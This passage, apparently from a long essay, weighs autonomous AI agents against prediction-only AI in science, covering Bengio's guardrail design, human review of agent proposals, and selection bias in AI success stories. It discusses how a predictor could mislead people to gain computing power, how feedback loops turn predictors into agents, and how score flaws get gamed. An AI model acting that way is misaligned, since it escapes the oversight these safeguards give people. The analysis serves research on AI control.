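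Their central condition is "consequence invariance", which means that training may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of past data, but never for what happens after people use its answers. A system rewarded for being right in the future could gain by making the world easier to predict, or by misleading people now so that they give it more computing power. Training only on a fixed record rewards neither.

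Under this condition, if people run an experiment based on the predictor's output, they cannot use the result to adjust the current model. They can only add it to a larger dataset for a later training run. The research cycle of 2025 can therefore continue, but each round ends with retraining.

Separate code around the predictor would carry out actions such as searching or using tools, and a guardrail would check them. The guardrail would use the predictor to estimate by what factor an action would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with doing nothing, and block the action if that factor is too large. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The guardrail would treat a rise in accident risk from 0.1% to 1% the same as a rise from 10% to 53%, because both multiply the odds by about ten.

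The mathematical argument does not cover agents that developers build on top of the predictor. The paper also sets out requirements rather than a finished system. In a spring 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the engineering and demonstrations as work for the next year or two.

In the same interview, Rob Wiblin asked whether a system that can't run experiments would be less intelligent. Bengio answered that a good predictor can be turned into a good estimator of information gain. But he said that a system built on top of it to tell people which experiment to do would "enter into the realm of agentic systems". He now plans an agentic Scientist AI as the step after the guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) reports that LawZero researchers are working on agentic extensions.

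Bengio now intends to build an agent, a notable shift from the 2025 paper, which promised experimental design without reinforcement learning agents. The promise still holds literally, since he wants to build the new agent without reinforcement learning. But anyone who cites Scientist AI as proof that research can do without agents should know about the shift. Bengio's stated reason is largely that companies and their customers want agents. He did not say that research would fail without them.

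The shift from predictor to agent is also partly a matter of definition. On one definition, software that only ranks experiments is still prediction-only, because a person decides what to do. Bengio's remark puts the line earlier, at advice about actions. On either definition, the software has become an agent once it runs its own top-ranked experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. Rowstron and Chadha, who work for ARIA, a British agency that funds research, describe such a loop in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). AI systems coupled to automated laboratories generate hypotheses, design and run the experiments, process the results and start again.

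### Do agents learn faster?

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will beat predictors in the market and surpass them in intelligence. The claim about intelligence matters more for science. When a model is trained on data people happen to have collected, many of the examples will teach it nothing new, whereas a system that chooses its own data can select the most informative examples.

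Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a compound kills a bacterium, and knows that the highest dose works. If she has to order all the tests in advance, she needs 999 to be certain. But if she sees each result before choosing the next test, she can start in the middle, discard half the remaining doses each time, and finish in 10. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

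This strongly supports choosing each experiment based on earlier results, but it is weaker support for autonomy, because the chemist could follow the halving rule by hand. A person testing doses suggested by a predictor would also finish in 10 tests. They could make fewer decisions by testing nine evenly spaced doses at once. Each round would then cut the possibilities to a tenth, from 1,000 to 100 to 10 to 1, so the search would take 27 tests but only three rounds.

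Two of Gwern's other examples are harder to answer in this way. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements contains hardly any successes to learn from. The arm has to try its best guess, see what happens and try a slightly better one. Both need a huge number of attempts, each depending on those before it, and no person could approve them one by one. Each attempt also takes almost no time or money, unlike experiments in much of science.

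Gwern also points out that people avoid their worst mistakes, so data from human experts leave out the situations in which a model most needs guidance. Fusion researchers have this problem, since most of their data come from safe and similar conditions. But damaging a reactor would cost just as much with an agent running the experiments, so if cost is the reason for the gap, an agent wouldn't close it.

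Many of the "actions" on Gwern's list happen entirely inside the computer, such as deciding which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to calculate and which training examples to use. AlphaFold 2 weighs some parts of its input more heavily than others and is still a predictor. These examples show that flexible computation helps, which defenders of predictors can accept.

Gwern also offers a proof, which he calls trivial, that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, and sometimes better, because it can choose not to act. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. But the proof compares only performance and leaves out the extra harm an agent could do, and that potential harm is why Bengio and colleagues wanted a predictor.

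The market argument rests on Amdahl's law, which also explains why AlphaFold can speed up drug development only so much. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the program's speed. Gwern expects firms to replace the person with AI, even if the AI is worse in other ways, but concedes that regulation and fear of disasters may slow this down. The forecast of what companies would build has held up well, and Bengio himself says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the world is demanding agents. But even if laboratories adopt agents, that doesn't show they need them, because competition can also reward speed at the expense of careful checking.

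The forum post *Tools want to become agents* raises the possibility that if people ask a capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out. This applies to a question such as "How should we cure this disease?" but hardly to "How much would experiment A tell us?", because the only possible answer to the second is a number. Narrow questions therefore give some protection, although somebody has to keep asking them when a broad one would be more convenient.

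### Amodei's virtual biologist

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues against thinking of AI as just a tool for analysing data. He imagines "a virtual biologist" that could do a human biologist's whole job, from planning experiments and carrying them out to inventing new methods. His company sells AI agents, but the essay gives reasons that can be checked.

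Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing, drives more than half of progress in biology. He argues that more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many could have been made years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

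That example is weaker than it looks. In the 1980s scientists had only noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. Experiments did not show that these were part of an immune system until 2007, so even a brilliant reader of the literature in 1990 would have lacked the crucial fact. Repeated success by the same people could reflect money and reputation as well as skill.

Even if Amodei is right about talent, his argument is for more intelligence, not necessarily for autonomy. A system that generates theories but never acts might produce the idea that a bacterial defence could edit genes. Amodei also allows that the virtual biologist could work by "simply telling humans which experiments to run", as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students.

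From the outside, this looks almost the same as the cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose, because in both the software suggests experiments and people run them. The difference is whether people really choose what to do. In a laboratory, the head decides and the students carry out the decisions. If people always do what the software suggests, it is directing the research in the same way, even though they run the experiments.

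Current practice is more modest than Amodei's picture. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large American research organisations, had partnered with Anthropic. Their laboratories were using its agents for analysis, annotation and coordination, which the article describes as the unglamorous work between discoveries.

### Safeguard or delay?

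Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that it is easy to turn a predictor into an agent by feeding its own outputs and new observations into its next query. They therefore want each query to run with no memory of earlier ones. But the result of one experiment is supposed to influence the next, so the predictor still has to receive that result somehow.

Researchers can retrain the model after every experiment, which keeps it a pure predictor but is slow and expensive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio mentioned a quicker way, which is to add the new results to the model's input, as people do with today's language models. That is half of the feedback loop that the 2025 paper warns against. The person who decides which results to add and which proposals to carry out then keeps the software from being an agent.

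How much that person slows the research depends on how long each experiment takes. Suppose a project needs 100 experiments in sequence, and the person takes an hour to check each result and approve the next step.

| Length of each experiment | Time without a person | Time with a person | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 100 hours | 361 times |
| 1 day | 100 days | 104 days | 1.04 times |
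| 3 months | 25 years | 25 years and 4 days | Almost none |

The person adds 100 hours in every row. This greatly slows quick computer simulations but barely affects animal studies, which Amodei says can take months or more. The real delays would be longer because people sleep. Amodei also says that when each experiment builds on the last, a project has a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can shorten. Removing the person doesn't shorten it much either.

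The number of experiments matters as well as their length. A laboratory running 9,000 three-month experiments would finish about 100 a day. At an hour each, checking them would take 13 people working full time. The laboratory could avoid this by having people approve batches or plans instead, but the software would then make more of the detailed choices and become more autonomous.

The person adds safety only to the extent that they would notice and reject bad proposals. Gwern doubts they would do so for long. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, people at first improved the computer's play by choosing among its suggested moves. By about 2007, the human's mistakes lost games more often than the computer's did. Gwern also cites drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking. The older mammogram software seems to have made some specialists similarly careless.

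A laboratory could copy Vara's delayed alert by having scientists record their choice of experiment before they see the software's ranking. They could also compare the predicted chance of each result with how often it occurred. The comparison would reveal systematic errors, but not whether accurate predictions were leading the research in a direction nobody had examined.

Human review is usually most worthwhile when it takes little time compared with the step being reviewed. An hour of thought before a three-month experiment is well spent, but approving every ten-second simulation would be pointless. The exceptions are quick steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset or ordering a dangerous chemical. A sensible laboratory would therefore require human approval for steps that are slow, expensive or irreversible, and let the software run the rest within fixed limits.

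LawZero proposes an automatic guardrail for steps too quick for people to approve, with people setting the level of risk at which it blocks an action. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that blocking is the cautious choice, and they say that cases in which doing nothing is risky need a separate analysis. A laboratory robot would run into such cases often. For example, if the robot had started a reaction that gives off heat, it would be dangerous for the guardrail to block the step that cools the flask.

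## What have autonomous systems achieved, and where?

By December 2026, AI agents had produced results that were not in any archive of known answers, including a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. How certain each result is depends largely on how easily people can check it. A computer can check a formal proof within a day, but a proposed drug must be tested in cells, then in animals, then in people.

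### Seventeen million lines of proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

where s can be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a finite value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other s except 1 itself. The extended function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that those other points all have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would mean that the prime numbers stray from their average density about as little as they possibly could. Computers had checked trillions of the points without finding an exception, but infinitely many remained, so only a proof could settle the question.

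On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof produced with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at Lean's core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Anyone who trusts that program needs to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

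The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reports that computer checks also confirmed it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Those checks included a generalised version of the hypothesis and a shorter, 76,000-line proof that appeared on 25 November.

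In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports Alpöge saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So a person chose the problem and steered much of the way, Claude made more of the choices towards the end, and software checked the result. This is the most impressive achievement on record, but other projects ran with much less human steering.

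Aletheia is a Google DeepMind system in which one program writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and another looks for flaws and sends the proofs back for revision. In February 2026 mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems as a contest called First Proof. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, reports that Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result. A checker that reads ordinary language can make mistakes, so these proofs needed more human attention than a Lean file does. Thang Luong, who led the project, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces proofs faster than people can review them.

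### Programs that compete on a score

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms. A person writes the problem as code and supplies a way to score any proposed solution. The system then runs unsupervised, generating many candidate programs, keeping those with the highest scores, and using them to produce the next generation.

Suppose a mathematician wants to pick as many whole numbers from 1 to 9 as possible without any three being evenly spaced, as 2, 5 and 8 are. The scoring code returns how many numbers a program picked, or zero if any three are evenly spaced. A program that works upwards and takes every number it can picks 1, 2, 4 and 5, and scores 4. A variant that sometimes skips a number might find 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9, and score 5. With nine numbers there are 512 possible selections, so a computer could try them all. With 100 numbers there are about 10^30, too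 many to try, so a clever program becomes useful, but the scoring code still takes a fraction of a second.

Google DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with helping design its next generation of AI chips, helping the mathematician Terence Tao solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and improving the analysis of genetic data. In each case the system could choose which programs to try, but it could not change the question or the score. A flaw in the scoring code would also mislead the system. If the code in the example did not reject repeated numbers, a program could get an arbitrarily high score by repeating 1 and 2. This is the "specification problem" that Kohli describes in agents that generate hypotheses.

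The same method can propose new materials, such as catalysts, but someone still has to make the high-scoring candidates and measure how well they work.

### Proteins that a robot can test

Protein design falls between mathematics and medicine, because a laboratory can test many designs fairly quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that two Claude models had designed binders, small proteins that latch on to a chosen target. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports success on 14 of 15 targets. Because that figure is a count of targets, we can't tell from it how many designs failed.

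People supplied a long prompt, internet access and a great deal of computing power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the models could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips in a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running constantly. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should bind, ran existing open-source programs for designing and folding proteins, and screened the candidates. Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, then made and measured the proteins. Adaptyv judged that Claude matched or beat human experts on many tasks, though Adaptyv worked with Anthropic on the project and sells this kind of testing.

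The folding programs that Claude used are prediction-only AI. They let the agent check designs by computer before the more expensive lab tests, much as AlphaFold 2 does for human protein designers. An agent's success in this field therefore depends partly on predictors and the archive of structures they were trained on.

### One hypothesis and five drugs

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist works on questions whose answers can't be scored automatically. A scientist describes a problem, and the system directs subagents that propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them and try again.

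José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, before publishing the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, and the one it ranked first was his team's own, that some of these bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Penadés suspected that someone had got into his computer, but Google assured him that the system had not seen his work.

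This was in effect a blind test like CASP's, but with a single target. It is also harder to keep fair, because CASP's organisers send out only a sequence of amino acids, while a specialist who has spent years on a problem may describe it in a way that points towards the answer. The test shows that Co-Scientist can reach a good hypothesis, but not how often. Co-Scientist did not save the team any time, because they had already finished the experiments that confirmed the hypothesis.

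In another project, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He chose two candidates from the literature and his own experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring and encouraged liver cells to regenerate.

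The test included too few drugs to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. Two of the five drugs worked, both from Co-Scientist's list of three. Equal skill would produce this result 30% of the time, because three of the ten possible pairs come entirely from that list. The finding may still matter for patients if either drug works outside a dish, which cell tests can't establish.

Judged by its output alone, Co-Scientist did what Bengio and colleagues want from a predictor. It returned a ranked list, and people decided what to test. The system acted autonomously between question and answer, when its subagents chose which ideas to pursue or drop.

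### The 950 agents

The result closest to open-ended research is also the most disputed. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found a previously unknown molecular system "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists gave one instruction, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The search then ran for 21.5 hours without human input, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. The widely reported "950 agents" were 949 separate sessions. In each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The agents gathered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 possible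 partner gene families, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

One agent read the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria, and noted a repeating pattern that it could see "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The company calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, where a row of repeats stores the guides that tell a cutting enzyme where to cut.

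In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's paper on the work, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why an ordinary program might have missed the discovery. Standard software for searching genetic databases sorts what it finds by features listed in advance, so it misses oddities outside the list. Human experts catch such oddities, but they can't read everything. At one minute per cluster, a person would need about 83 forty-hour weeks to read all 200,000 clusters. An agent's ability to notice unlisted oddities at that scale is a real advantage, and it bears on a weakness of expected information gain, which ignores possibilities nobody has written down.

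People did the laboratory work. Anthropic's scientists found that cells produce a set of distinct short RNAs from the row of repeats. In data that other researchers had already published, these made up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The virus evidently uses the repeats, but nobody knows what for. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it can edit genes.

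Outside biologists disagreed about what to call this. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, found the work "genuinely intriguing". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems do "grunt work" well under expert direction, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. O'Donnell (2026), in MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, describes a widely shared post, endorsed by Eli Lilly's chief executive, in which a biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

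Zhang's own research supports that objection. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, his team searched for relatives of known proteins and used a language model trained on proteins to group the results. One group stood out because its genes contained regularly spaced repeats reminiscent of CRISPR. The team found more than 20,000 of these proteins, mostly in viruses that infect bacteria, and worked out that the repeats encode RNA guides. So people using a predictor had already found something very similar and gone further towards explaining it.

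Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already described the same patterns in unpublished work. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Recul reports that Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove any link, but he suspects the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). Outsiders can't yet compare the two bodies of work. If Mestre is right, the agents reached in a day what a doctoral researcher had already reached with AI as an assistant, so the gain was speed.

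### Why slow, noisy tests hold agents back

Google DeepMind calls AI agents "conjecture machines" because they make it easier to generate ideas but not to find out which ones are true. The resulting backlog of ideas awaiting experiments is the validation bottleneck. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) also contrasts generating ideas with testing them. In mathematics and program search, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates because checking each one takes almost no effort. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

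Suppose an agent produces 10,000 ideas, of which 10 are right. If the ideas are formal proofs, a computer checks all of them, keeps the 10 and discards the rest. Now suppose they are ideas about drugs, and the available cell test detects 80% of real effects but also gives a false alarm for 5% of useless compounds. The laboratory can retest whatever passes:

| | Tests run | Real effects that pass | False alarms that pass |
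|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10,000 | 8 | 500 |
| Second round | 508 | 6.4 | 25 |
| Third round | 31 | 5.1 | 1.2 |

After one round of testing, fewer than 2% of the passes are real. After three rounds most are real, but the laboratory has rejected about half of the good ideas. Retesting works this well only if the errors are independent. For example, a compound that passes the first test only because it glows under the microscope will pass the third for the same reason.

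Time is the larger problem, because a laboratory that can run 100 tests every two weeks would need almost four years to test the first round of 10,000 ideas. If the agent produced 100,000 ideas instead, the proof checker would find ten times as many correct proofs, but the laboratory would find no more drugs because it would already be working at full capacity. The agent would also learn slowly, because the laboratory would give it only 2,600 unreliable results a year, whereas AlphaGo had millions of clear ones.

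Better ranking would help much more than extra ideas. If the 200 most promising candidates contained all 10 real effects, the laboratory could test all 200 in a month. The researchers who discovered halicin benefited from this kind of ranking by a prediction-only network, so a system can relieve the bottleneck without autonomy, provided it can estimate its confidence reliably. AlphaFold reports its confidence in each part of a structure, but Google DeepMind acknowledges that nobody has solved the equivalent problem for open-ended scientific reasoning. If an agent is equally confident about all 10,000 ideas, the laboratory can't tell which to test first. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) warns that a flood of hypotheses without reliable ways to test them could set science back.

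Agents can speed up some of the work around an experiment. In a test described in Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude analysed a contract laboratory's raw data in about 20 minutes and put a compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%. Automated laboratories could speed up the experiments themselves, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them. Google DeepMind, which is also investing in such laboratories, cautions that they are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster.

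### Labels on demand

Supervised learning from existing labels could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis, because no archive of proofs of open conjectures exists to learn from. The same goes for an algorithm better than any that people have written. A cheap checker makes up for the missing archive. Each time an agent proposes something, the checker returns a verdict, which serves as a new label, and the agent can ask for as many as it likes. This suggests a rough map of where each kind of system has done well:

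| | New answers cheap to check | New answers costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Large archive of known answers** | Weather forecasts | Protein structures, breast screening |
| **No such archive** | Formal proofs, program search | Causes of a disease, what ART does |

Prediction-only AI had its celebrated successes in the top row, and agents have had their clearest successes in the bottom left. In the bottom right, where much of open-ended research lies, agents have so far produced mainly promising leads.

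Some research therefore gains from autonomy, sometimes more than a person with a predictor could match in practice. Approving the first Riemann proof at ten seconds a line would take a person more than 20 years of full-time work. Approving the shorter version would take about five weeks, but a person or a system had to find it. AlphaEvolve is better evidence for autonomy itself, because it runs unattended, whereas Alpöge guided Claude.

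These wins have a lot in common with AlphaFold's. The question was fixed, everyone agreed what counted as success, and the system could get almost immediate feedback while it worked, as Wei's verifier's law would predict. Anthropic itself observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. The wins show that agents can succeed without labels, but don't show whether they could also do without a good test.

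The thin record in biology may partly reflect how recent the work is. Anthropic formed its biology group only in the spring of 2026, and a drug that passed a cell test this year could not have finished clinical trials. But some researchers who want AI in every part of the research cycle don't want it to make the decisions. In the research that Zitnik and colleagues propose, AI reviews hypotheses as results arrive and records which result bears on which hypothesis, while scientists choose the experiments.

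## Is it selection bias to generalise from these cases?

Selection bias is the error of choosing cases in a way related to the result being studied. Protein structure, weather forecasting and breast screening are a clear example, because people remember them for successful prediction, the result in question. The successes are real, but they can support only some conclusions about the rest of science.

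### Half the information

Political scientists had the same difficulty explaining why some developing countries grew so quickly. Many of them studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, where governments had kept tight control of workers and unions, and several scholars concluded that controlling labour helps an economy to grow. Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, tested the idea on a much wider group of developing countries. She scored each country's repression of labour from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only about 7% of the variation in growth, and if anything the more repressive countries grew more slowly.

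Geddes explains that someone who studies only successes collects "only half the information needed", because they learn what the successes have in common but not whether the failures share it. Choosing cases by something related to success causes the same problem. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to explain more than half of the variation in growth. But East Asian economies grew by about 5% a year on average and African ones by about 1%, so anyone who studied only East Asia was selecting fast growers. Similarly, a researcher who studied every AI project in structural biology, including the failures, would still get too favourable a view of prediction, because few other fields have anything like the Protein Data Bank.

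Geddes thinks studies of successes are good for suggesting causes but bad for testing them. The features that the three fields share are therefore only possible causes of their success. RNA structures and the effects of altering genes, where the right labels were scarce and prediction did badly, are a partial test of whether those features matter.

### Two hundred imaginary problems

Suppose science consists of 200 problems. Twenty have all the features that suit prediction, and prediction-only AI has solved 18 of them (90%). The other 180 lack at least one of those features, and the AI has solved 9 of them (5%). In total, it has solved 27 of the 200 problems, or 13.5%.

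Somebody who hears only about successes sees 27 solved problems, of which 18 have all the features. At least two other imaginary sciences would look exactly the same to them:

| | Problems with all the features | Problems lacking some | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science 1 | 18 of 20 solved (90%) | 9 of 180 solved (5%) | 13.5% |
| Science 2 | 18 of 20 solved (90%) | 9 of 10 solved (90%) | 90% |
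| Science 3 | 18 of 120 solved (15%) | 9 of 60 solved (15%) | 15% |

Prediction solves almost everything in Science 2 and very little in Science 3. In both, the features make no difference to whether it succeeds, although two-thirds of the successes have them. An observer who also knew the total number of problems could work out the overall success rate. The observer would need to know how many of the unsolved problems have the features to find out whether the features matter.

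### Which group does a new problem belong to?

Even a complete count of cases would not settle what to expect of a new problem, because every new case belongs to many reference classes, the sets of cases from which someone might generalise to it. For example, in the 2024 blind test of RNA prediction, 21 of the 36 single chains (58%) received an acceptable prediction, but only 2 of the 17 chains with no similar structure in the archive (12%) did. A newly discovered RNA unlike anything in the archive belongs to both groups, so its estimated chance of an acceptable prediction is either 58% or 12%, depending on which group is used as the reference class.

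The narrower group is the better guide here, since a similar known structure clearly helps. But the group can't be narrowed indefinitely, because one defined by every detail of the new RNA would contain only that RNA and have no record to learn from.

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main theories of probability all face versions of this problem, except those too uninformative to guide decisions. Some other philosophers think it arises only when probability is defined as a frequency. Hájek recommends treating every probability as conditional, so that the RNA has one chance given that it is a single chain and another given that nothing similar is in the archive. He concedes that this doesn't tell people which condition to rely on when they have to act.

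Whether science can manage with prediction is too vague a question to have a single answer, because the answer depends on which problems are grouped together. Someone who reasons from AlphaFold to cancer treatment has put both in a class such as "hard problems in biology". Someone who rejects the comparison has probably used a class such as "problems with 140,000 labelled examples". The second class is better supported because labels affect whether prediction works, but the evidence for that comes from cases where prediction failed as well as from AlphaFold.

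### Three filters

At least three filters separate the problems of science from the successes that people remember.

Developers start with problems that already look solvable, which is a sensible way for a company to spend its money. Hassabis has published his criteria for choosing them. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, the physicist Nick McGreivy (2025) describes the same habit among academics, who he says assume that AI will be the solution and then look for a problem. McGreivy spent his doctorate trying to use neural networks to solve partial differential equations, which describe how things like fluids change across space and time. When he compared the networks with the best conventional methods, most of their advantage disappeared.

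Stephan Hoyer, who leads a Google Research team that had reached similar conclusions, called McGreivy's findings a good summary of why he had moved on to weather and climate. Hoyer also helped create WeatherBench 2, the public test for weather models. So at least one of the people behind AI's progress in weather forecasting came to it from a problem on which AI had done badly. His move was sensible, but it means we can learn little from AI's success in weather about the problem he left.

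Researchers also gather in fields with plenty of data. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, identified 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They measured the range of topics in a batch of papers as the distance from the batch's average point to the paper furthest from it. This range was 4.63% smaller for the typical batch of AI papers than for the typical batch of other papers, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

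One unusual paper can change this measure a lot. If four papers lie at 0, 2, 4 and 10 on a line, their average is 4 and the furthest paper is 6 away from it. Moving the last paper to 6 lowers both the average and the furthest distance to 3. Hao and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the median over 1,000 batches in each field, and AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which reflects how evenly papers are spread over topics. But the gap between AI papers and other papers is small, and it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed, especially as fewer than 1% of the papers used AI.

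Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, the impact of its earlier papers and its priority for funders were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used, while the availability of data seemed to be a major factor. Scientists also have a career incentive to work where data is plentiful, since those who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI is the cause. AI's scientific record therefore comes disproportionately from topics that already had plentiful data, one of the features that suit prediction.

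Finally, failures are less likely to reach print, and people forget many of those that do. McGreivy first tried a popular method called the physics-informed neural network. It failed on equations slightly different from those in the paper that introduced it, and he reported this only on a poster at an obscure conference. Four years passed before anybody published a paper on how the method fails. McGreivy and his adviser later reviewed 82 articles that used AI to solve equations for fluids. In 76 of them the researchers said they had beaten a standard method, but in 60 of those 76 they had compared their network with a weak baseline.

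*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology that suggests how many negative results can go missing from journals. It covered 152 ordinary papers and 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. In the ordinary papers 96% of the results were positive, against 44% in the Registered Reports. If 100 studies produced 44 positive results and 56 negative ones, and journals printed all the positive ones, they would have to leave out about 54 of the negative ones to reach 96%. This probably overstates the loss, because researchers may keep Registered Reports for riskier ideas, and some may rework a negative result until it looks positive. Even so, a reader of the ordinary papers would have a very poor idea of how often the hypotheses were right.

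Published corrections can go unnoticed. Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, describes a *Nature Communications* paper that used a model trained on 22 million enzymes to predict the functions of 450 unknown ones. The paper drew 22,000 views, while the work that exposed its errors got little attention. DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, announced 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023. According to McGreivy, materials scientists who examined them judged them "mostly junk". A fair count of DeepMind's scientific predictors would have to include the one that produced these structures.

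The biologist Claus Wilke takes the sceptical side in his essay *We Still Can't Predict Much of Anything in Biology*. The magazine editor Clara Collier summarises it in *AI After Drug Development*, her interview with Abhishaike Mahajan. In her summary, biologists have seen many generations of software that was supposed to predict what proteins do, and even the good recent tools leave gaps that only extensive testing and a researcher's judgement can fill.

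### What three successes can support

None of the three filters undermines the claim that some valuable science doesn't need autonomous AI, because a single example is enough to establish it, however people came across that example.

Showing that most science doesn't need autonomous AI would take far more than three cases, even if they were chosen at random. If a share q of all scientific problems needs autonomy, the chance that none of three random problems needs it is (1 − q)³. For q = 0.63 this is about 5%, so finding no need for autonomy in three random problems would be just about compatible with nearly two-thirds of problems needing it. The same result in thirty random problems would lower that upper limit to about 10%. People chose protein structure, weather and breast screening because AI had succeeded there, so these cases don't provide even the weak limit that three random ones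 would.

*Insights and Pitfalls*, a 1996 article by the political scientists David Collier and James Mahoney, observes that debates about selection bias sometimes get bogged down in misunderstandings about the outcome under study. Something similar happens here. People chose the three cases because prediction solved the problem, but they use them to draw a conclusion about a different outcome, that autonomy would have added little.

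Prediction can solve a small share of all problems but a large share of the solvable ones. In Science 1, it solves 27 of the 200 problems, or 13.5%. If agents could solve only 5 of the remaining 173, then 27 of the 32 problems that either could solve, or 84%, would need no autonomy. If agents could solve 100 of them, the share would be 27 of 127, or 21%. A low success rate for predictors is therefore not evidence for agents unless we also know how agents do on the same problems. People using predictors might also solve some of the remaining problems later.

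One clear counterexample would refute the claim that no science needs autonomy, but no number of successes with prediction-only AI could prove it. A counterexample would be a problem that an agent solved and that people with good predictors could not have solved in a reasonable time. This is hard to establish for any particular result, because nobody runs the same project both with and without an agent.

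### Replies to the charge

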